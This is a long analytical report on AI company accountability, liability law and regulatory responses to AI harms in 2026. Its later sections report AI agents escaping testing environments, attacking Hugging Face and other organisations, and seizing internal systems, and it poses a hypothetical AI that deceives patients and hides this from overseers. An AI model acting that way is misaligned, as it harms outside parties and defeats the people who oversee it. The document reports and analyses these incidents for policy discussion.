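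The new body would choose a set of capability tests, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a "Frontier Model". At first, companies would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. In time they would write secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass. Once the reviews had proved reliable, a Frontier Model would have to pass one before it could be sold in the United States. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

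Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. If the body could guarantee to the chief executive in the race that her rival would stop when she did, *p* would rise to 100%, and stopping would remove the danger from both companies for as long as the agreement held.

The idea won support quickly. Hassabis said that the heads of the other major labs agreed with it at a high level and that he hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body by September. But the leaders disagreed about the government's role. According to Axios, Hassabis proposed a voluntary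 start, while Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that could block releases from its first day.

Critics doubt that reviewers can restrain the companies that pay them. Karpf was writing about a related plan of Amodei's to place outside evaluators inside each company, but his objection also applies to a body funded mostly by the industry. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Banks accept supervisors in their offices only because the government requires it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

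The proposal also gives a reason to doubt that companies will hold back on their own. Hassabis writes that the risks are manageable if developers give themselves enough time, but admits that "we aren't doing that", because they are caught in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He has good reason to think well of his own company, yet he does not claim that its good intentions are enough.

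### The defence of voluntary commitments

Londoño is more comfortable with voluntary measures. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), Londoño called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open. In the Washington Examiner, he warned against rigid rules that "could smother a fast-moving technology" before anyone knew how much good it might do.

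The best argument for his position is that companies and officials can write and refine voluntary commitments much faster than legislators can pass laws. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar made this argument in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), a response to an earlier set of White House pledges. It has become stronger since then. Amodei worries that AI could go from an amusement to something like a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress may need to act. If that happens, a law could come too late to prevent a disaster.

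Londoño does attach conditions. When reports suggested that the White House would keep its voluntary testing framework secret, he objected that a secret framework would not reassure anyone, according to the Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone* (2026). By November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he favoured light legislation on the main concerns. Peter Wildeford had reached a similar view during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he called voluntary commitments a better start than they might seem but thought that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

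A company can drop a promise as quickly as it adopted it, sometimes within a week. Publication makes a reversal visible, which is why Londoño's objection to secret frameworks matters. Whether anyone could then make the company keep the promise depends on its customers, its employees and governments.

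## The case that outside pressure matters more than past conduct

A third position is that a company's record reflects the pressure it was under at the time, and that whether it keeps its promises depends on who can make it do so. On this view, how a company will handle a catastrophic risk depends on who can inspect its work, who can punish it, and whether its rivals would share the losses if it failed. Most of the argument comes from lawyers who want AI companies to pay for the risks they take, though they write more about incentives than about any company's past.

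A leader's fears may do little to restrain an AI company. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. Musk said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the Terminator real. He then concluded that the technology was coming whatever he did. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said. He did not say that he had stopped being afraid.

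Suppose that without outside pressure, a company with a good record would take a dangerous shortcut 40% of the time, and a company with a bad record 60% of the time. Suppose also that with inspectors in the building and a large penalty likely, these figures would fall to 10% and 15%. The company with the bad record would then be much safer under pressure than the company with the good record would be without it. These numbers are invented, and the third position is right only if the real ones are roughly similar.

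If outside pressure drives how a company behaves, its record is a reliable guide only while that pressure stays the same. A company may have a clean record because its inspectors are strict, and behave worse once they leave.

### Charging companies for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers take too many risks because other people would bear most of the harm. He proposes to correct this through tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. They usually have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as people who blast with dynamite already do.

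Weil thinks courts ask too little in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, he writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask AI companies whether they ran the standard tests, but not whether they should have released the model at all. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School disagrees. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks a jury could judge the release of a dangerous model the same way.

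Neither rule does much about the worst disasters. A company that causes one may be judgment-proof, meaning the harm exceeds everything it owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, for near misses.

He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

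ordinary damages = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

punitive damages = 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each patient would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. A company that expected awards like these would have to treat a catastrophic risk as a cost, even if the catastrophe never happened.

The pessimists treat unanswered harms as evidence of what a company or its setting is like. For Weil, an unanswered near miss is also a lost chance to deter something worse. By Amodei's account, OpenAI's agents caused little harm when they attacked outside computer systems, so ordinary damages would have been small. Under Weil's rule, a court could also have made the company pay for the harm a similar failure might have caused.

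American law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed ordinary damages. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which is very uncertain. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any safety rule depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He thinks imprecise estimates are acceptable as long as juries don't err consistently in one direction.

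A more serious limit is the number of near misses. For companies to bear the full cost of the risk, each near miss has to carry its share of the catastrophe:

damages per near miss = cost of a catastrophe ÷ near misses for each catastrophe

In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil estimates that insurance policies currently reach about $10 billion at most. If a company can pay no more than that, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards for those near misses can add up to the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. With only ten near misses, the awards can add up to no more than $100 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

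Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion, and proposes setting the highest damages for the kinds of small harm whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. It would be hard to judge which harms those are for an AI system that behaved well until it had the chance to do something much worse.

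### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, the other leading companies would have to cover the rest of the damages. He modelled this "shared residual liability" on the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

Suppose one company causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. Under the scheme, its rivals owe the remaining $400 billion, and a rival with a 20% share owes $80 billion. If that rival thinks there is a 1% chance of such a disaster each year, it expects to pay an average of $800 million a year. It therefore has a strong reason to care how its competitor tests models, much as nuclear plant operators have a reason to inspect one another.

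Friedman expects companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and by sharing tools that keep AI systems under control. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer better cover to members that meet higher standards. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution.

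A company might take less care if it knew others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the others pay only after the company has spent everything it has. But he worries that a bankrupt company's staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous owner, so he also considers asking the others to pay sooner, perhaps as a loan the company must repay.

The scheme may look unfair to careful companies, since the rival in the example owes $80 billion for something it didn't do. Friedman would set each company's share according to its "riskiness", but the measures he suggests are computing power, revenue from AI and the number of parameters in its models (the values a model learns in training). These track a company's size much better than its care, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. Audit results would be a fairer basis, but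 someone would have to carry out the audits. A better defence of the scheme is that without it, the victims would bear the loss, and they are even less to blame than the rivals.

The rivals would also have a reason to help the responsible company win in court, because they would owe nothing unless it lost. Friedman accepts that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found AI companies liable.

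### A bill for a hundred deaths

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill that any American state could adopt. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the developer of an advanced AI model would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
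- serious injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can be counted together over twelve months across all of one developer's models. A single death like Thongbue Wongbandue's would not meet the definition, but a hundred such deaths in a year apparently would, if a court accepted that one company's chatbots had caused them.

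The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run. The developer's model must also work across at least two kinds of mental task and be capable of catastrophic harm. The bill puts the computing figure in brackets so that each state can choose its own. Any figure may soon be outdated, because later developers may reach the same abilities with less computing power.

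If several developers had built on one another's work, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and that company could then claim contributions from the others. A careful developer could have to pay the full amount itself if the others were bankrupt. Developers that release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run or modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. No developer could argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. Universities, ordinary users and businesses that only use the model would be exempt.

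"We can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care," the institute wrote in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The pessimists would agree, but the case for the bill doesn't depend on that claim. The institute also argues that the danger remains even with safeguards, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company.

A bill in Illinois uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). In *A Framework for the Private Governance of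 Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that volunteer, which would then be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Ball's proposal weakens the threat of punishment but adds inspection, whereas a company could satisfy the Illinois bill with documents it wrote itself.

### When lawsuits come too late

Courts act slowly, and only after someone has been hurt. Weil answers that expecting to pay is what changes a company's decisions, so legislators should settle the rules before the first big case. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous abilities of their models. A company that could neither buy a policy nor show that it could cover the loss itself would not be allowed to deploy the model.

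Insurers may not be able to do that job. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff write that when insurers began to cover cyberattacks, they had little data, relied on questionnaires to judge customers' security, and mostly set prices by revenue or industry. Companies that invested in better security often paid no less. Many insurers are now withdrawing from AI coverage. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If that continued, Weil's requirement would exclude every developer not rich enough to insure itself.

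Strict liability also requires the victim to prove that the AI system caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff note that when a hacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They favour laws that make companies report risks and incidents, which would also give courts and insurers better evidence. Weil accepts that some causal chains are too long for any lawsuit. If one company's release of its model weights led a rival to rush out something dangerous, the rival's victims could not plausibly sue the first company.

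It is less clear how strict liability would affect useful work. Weil argues that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Suppose releasing a security tool would earn its maker $100 million, save other people $1 billion, and help criminals do $300 million of damage. Society would gain $800 million, but a strictly liable company would lose $200 million, so it would not release the tool. Weil would subsidize these wider benefits, but officials would then have to estimate the benefits.

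Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that liability can discourage companies from doing research that everyone else depends on, because a company that looks for dangers in its own model and records them creates evidence for people who may sue it. Legislators could impose extra damages on companies that failed to investigate, or make their directors personally liable, but he doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. Now that highly dangerous abilities are emerging, he wants the law to make developers investigate their models' risks and to give independent inspectors the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

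By September 2026, some senators were considering whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would also let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill might therefore increase federal oversight while displacing the kind of liability law that the Future of Life Institute wants states to pass.

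### Where the three positions part

People who think outside pressure matters more than past conduct agree with the pessimists that companies take more risks when they expect no penalty. The two sides disagree about how much the past matters once the penalties change. A pessimist who believes that neglect becomes a habit would still distrust a company years after a new law, while someone who believes in pressure would expect the company to improve fairly soon.

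People who hold this view agree with the companies' defenders that a poor record on privacy may reveal little about how a company would handle a dangerous model, and that even well-meaning leaders struggle to hold back alone. Hassabis's proposed standards body is itself a form of outside pressure. But they would not rely on a founder's conscience, or a company's fear of its own ruin, as a substitute for outside inspection.

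Much of the disagreement depends on five questions of fact.

1. How much AI harm has gone unanswered? The pessimists need the share to be large. The defenders expect many of the cases to involve unsettled law or uncertain causes.
2. Do companies that neglect small harms also neglect large ones? The pessimists think so, and the defenders think catastrophe is different. If pressure matters most, the two should go together mainly where the same inspectors and penalties cover both.
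3. How did self-regulation work in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation? Success without much outside enforcement would favour the defenders. If it worked only where someone could inspect and punish, that would favour the case for pressure.
4. Do penalties change what companies do next? The case for outside pressure would be badly damaged if they don't. The pessimists could explain such a result by habit, and the defenders rely on penalties least.
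5. What have AI companies given up so far to reduce catastrophic risk? Costly restraint that no law or threat of one had prompted would support the defenders. Restraint that came and went with political pressure would support the third position, and the pessimists expect to find very little of either.

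## How much AI harm has gone unanswered

Nobody knows what share of AI harm has gone unanswered, because there is no complete list of the harms. Incident databases such as the OECD's rely heavily on news reports, and people who lose a job offer because of a faulty hiring tool may never learn that AI was involved. Researchers can still check what followed the harms that became public.

The table sorts the best-known cases by their status in early December 2026. Pending harms are still unanswered, but a court or regulator is examining them.

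| Position | Harm | Company | What the company did | What courts or regulators did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered for authors | Copying of pirated books and, allegedly, songs | Anthropic | Agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion | A judge ruled against keeping pirated books; music publishers sued in 2023 and 2026 | 13 months from the authors' lawsuit to the settlement |
| Answered for five sets of plaintiffs | Harm to minors, including suicides | Character.AI | Restricted under-18s, settled five cases, then filed for bankruptcy | No verdict in the settled cases; states have raised open safety issues in the bankruptcy | 15 months from the first lawsuit to the settlements |
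| Answered in part | Sexualised images of real people | xAI | Restricted its image tools | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok; British and EU regulators opened investigations | About two weeks to the first block |
| Pending | Deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT | OpenAI | Added parental controls | A California court is handling many lawsuits together; nine states have sued over safety claims | More than 15 months since the first lawsuit |
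| Pending | Agents' attacks on Hugging Face and others | OpenAI | Published a technical report and paused some training | California sued; the European Commission may open a formal investigation | Four months to California's lawsuit |
| Pending | Agents' access to three organisations | Anthropic | Disclosed the breaches | The Commission asked questions and may open a formal investigation | No penalty since the summer of 2026 |
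| Unanswered | Death of Thongbue Wongbandue | Meta | Declined to comment | No reported action | More than 20 months so far |

### The answers so far

Anthropic's payment to authors is by far the largest known response to a harm in the table. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and authors sued it in August 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September for about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

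Unlike most victims of AI, the authors could claim damages without proving financial loss. American copyright law sets damages for each work, from $750 up to $150,000 for deliberate copying.

lowest award = 500,000 × $750 = $375 million

highest award = 500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion

A company facing that range of outcomes has good reason to settle. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, and in January 2026 they sued again, this time over pirated songs, seeking more than $3 billion. Defenders of AI companies can fairly say the law on training was unsettled, but that excuse is much weaker for piracy.

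No law sets an amount like this for the death of a child. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters or with bots modelled on celebrities. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that its bots sent children sexual content or encouraged self-harm and violence. The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

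Character.AI had by then stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots and had added pop-ups pointing people to mental health services. So the families obtained a settlement and a safer product, but no court finding on whether the chatbot had caused the deaths. Because the terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the payments were large enough to worry another company.

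On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. Lawsuits were only part of the cause of the bankruptcy, which may look like the heaviest penalty in the table. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation to the court, which listed high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Character.AI was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

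Character.AI's bankruptcy may make it harder for other victims to hold the company accountable. A Chapter 11 filing halts most private lawsuits, and people with unpaid claims have to compete with other creditors. The company reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, so a few large awards could have left it unable to pay any more. Its founders had already returned to Google, and the chief executive hired to improve its reputation for safety had moved to Disney. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

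Officials reacted much faster to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations in January, and xAI restricted who could make images and how they could edit pictures of real people.

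The Grok images were public and their victims recognisable, and a government can block a service without first proving in court that its maker was negligent. But a temporary block doesn't compensate the women in the pictures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

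### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025. Many other lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California when it filed four more on October 14, 2026. California's courts are handling many of these cases together.

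One of the new lawsuits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, which Tech Justice Law (2026) attributes to OpenAI's negligence. In another, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A widow says it helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims.

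State governments have chosen an easier case to prove. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states say OpenAI broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and they cite an app rating that presented ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

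A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. That makes a penalty more likely, but it also means that OpenAI could pay a large sum without any court deciding whether ChatGPT caused a death. The families' own lawsuits would still have to resolve that question.

### The agents that got out

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face contacted the company.

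*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's lawyers it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state lists earlier incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a library of shared software. Agents also took data from Australian government websites, and in one case gained control of key systems inside OpenAI, including the one that stores its passwords.

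Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Amodei's point that the attack by OpenAI's agents did little damage is fair with respect to injuries and financial losses. But according to California, some of the agents reached records containing employees' names, birth dates and addresses. That breached the employees' privacy, whether or not anyone misused the data.

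But many such incidents do no harm. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of those examined so far were not known to have hurt anyone outside the companies. These cases may be important warnings, but a count of unanswered harms should leave them out.

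By the end of September 2026, no US federal penalty was on record for the agents' attacks. State officials and a private group acted first. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face attack. On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to halt development of OpenAI's models, arguing that the company could not regulate its own technology. OpenAI replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

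The next day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The state of California sued on November 16, calling OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and accusing the company of misleading people about its testing. The state alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If the state can prove this, the attack will be strong evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

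California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any gains from them, and fines of $2,500 for each violation. The size of the fines depends on what the court counts as a violation. Suppose it counted each of 80 losses of control once, or instead counted each of a million people whom OpenAI had misled:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

A company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice the smaller sum. The larger one would exceed Anthropic's settlement with authors.

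OpenAI objected that California had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The request for equal treatment is reasonable, since Anthropic's model also broke into other organisations. But the objection is a poor argument for self-regulation, because legislators have less reason to leave the problem to any of the leading companies if all of them have trouble containing their models.

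### What the EU can now do

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can:

- demand documents and information
- require access to a model and evaluate it
- order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher

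A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

The European Commission began by writing to AI companies about their safety measures and training methods, and had contacted more than 30 by late August, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents on the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

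*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Any fine would come after the investigations opened.

There may never be a fine, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. The exemption does not include testing "in real world conditions", which might help the Commission, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and attacking Hugging Face was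 not the intended purpose of these agents.

This legal question matters for catastrophic risk because a dangerous model could escape before its developer had decided whether to sell it. If the companies' lawyers are right, the EU's main AI law does not cover that stage, and how careful a company is during testing would depend more on its own choices and on other laws.

### Why answers take so long

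In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. That can be impossible for an individual even when a product has clearly harmed a group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people use a chatbot and 1,500 of them die by suicide in a given period, when 1,000 would have done so even without the chatbot.

chance that the chatbot caused a given death = extra deaths ÷ all deaths = 500 ÷ 1,500 = 33%

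In this example the chatbot has caused 500 deaths, but no family could win on the statistics alone, because the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death is below 50%. A family needs evidence about its own case, and chat records can supply it, which is one reason these lawsuits exist. The family of the woman with epilepsy may be able to point to the schedule she followed. In the Florida State University case, a gunman did the killing, so the widow has to prove more steps linking the chatbot's advice to the death.

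Cause is much easier to prove in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. It is harder to establish what duty OpenAI broke. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. In the Florida State University case, the two sides also dispute whether the constitutional right to free speech protects OpenAI.

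Legislators have settled some of these points. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), though OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". An EU directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial software, including AI.

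Even a strong case can spend months on preliminary questions, such as which court will hear it. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims in parallel.

Companies also hold most of the evidence. California demanded documents from OpenAI in September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted papers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. A confidential settlement keeps the evidence private permanently, so the next family to sue may have to start without any of it.

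Regulators have few people to do this work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. They have more than 30 companies to question, which leaves little more than one person per company, and the companies can afford far larger legal teams.

### How far "unanswered" is true

Any count of unanswered harms is misleading because answers are delayed. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's case settled nearly two years later, in January 2026. Suppose every AI harm were answered exactly two years after it happened, and the number of harms doubled each year, from 100 in the first year to 800 in the fourth. At the end of the fourth year, 1,200 of the 1,500 harms would be unanswered, even though all of them would be answered within two years.

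| Year of the harm | Number of harms | Answered by the end of year four |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 200 | 200 |
| Three | 400 | 0 |
| Four | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 300 |

At the end of the fourth year, 80% of the harms would be unanswered, even though all of them would eventually be answered. If the number of harms had stayed at 100 a year, the figure would be 50%. AI use has grown very quickly, so a high share of unanswered harms in 2026 partly reflects how recent most of them are. It would be much more damning if the harms of 2023 and 2024 were still unanswered in 2028.

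A list of famous cases errs in the opposite direction. Lawyers and officials prefer cases with sympathetic victims and plenty of publicity, so the table probably makes AI companies look more accountable than they are. In Australia, a man asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Nobody is likely to spend thousands of dollars suing over a lost place in a class, and the person who lost it might not know whether to sue the company that made the model, the company that built the agent, or the man who used it.

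The label "unanswered" therefore fits some kinds of harm better than others. It is plainly false for authors whose books Anthropic pirated, because they could identify what the company had taken and the law already set damages for it. It is also too strong for sexualised images, at least where governments quickly blocked the service, though a block does little for the victims.

The label "unanswered" was mostly accurate for deaths linked to chatbots until January 2026 and is now only partly accurate. Character.AI has settled with some families, and OpenAI faces so many lawsuits that it will probably pay something eventually. But in these cases somebody had kept the conversations and found a lawyer. Wongbandue's family also had the conversations, but his death still has no reported answer.

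The pessimists' case is strongest for diffuse harms, such as biased decisions, poor advice and the loss of skills or privacy. Patients have sued American health insurers, alleging that the insurers' AI systems wrongly denied them care, and the states suing OpenAI mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. But most people with complaints like these have little to gain from a lawsuit, and many will never know they have a complaint. The great majority of such harms probably go unanswered, although nobody has the figures to prove it.

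Of the harms on record, the break-ins by AI agents come closest to a catastrophic risk, so they are the best available evidence of how officials would respond to one. California sued within four months, much sooner than any state sued Meta over harm to teenagers. Yet five months after the Hugging Face attack, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was known to have paid a penalty over the break-ins. A company deciding how carefully to test its next model would have good reason to expect an investigation, but much less to expect a heavy fine.

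## Whether neglect of small harms goes with neglect of large ones

Safety engineers have argued for nearly a century over whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers still use this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, to decide where to focus.

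The triangle combines two claims. The first is that minor accidents greatly outnumber major ones. That is true of almost any workplace, well run or not, so it does little to predict who will have the next disaster. The second is that minor and major accidents have the same causes. The inference from conduct depends on a version of this second claim being true of AI companies.

Nobody can recheck Heinrich's figures, because his original data are no longer available and his categories were vague. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, describe a long dispute over his theory. One critic, Fred Manuele, argued that deaths often occur without lesser accidents as a warning. Yorio and Moore tested Heinrich's theory on American mines, which have to report both deaths and lesser accidents.

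### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. For each mine, they counted one year's injuries and near misses (reportable accidents that injured nobody), then checked whether anyone died there the next year. They found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year, or roughly one in every 300 years of mine operation, calculated from their figures.

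They gave their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a death double, which for such a rare event is almost the same as doubling the chance. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Mine's record in one year | Odds ratio for a death the next year | Odds ratio allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Each permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Each injury that cost working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
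| Each lesser injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
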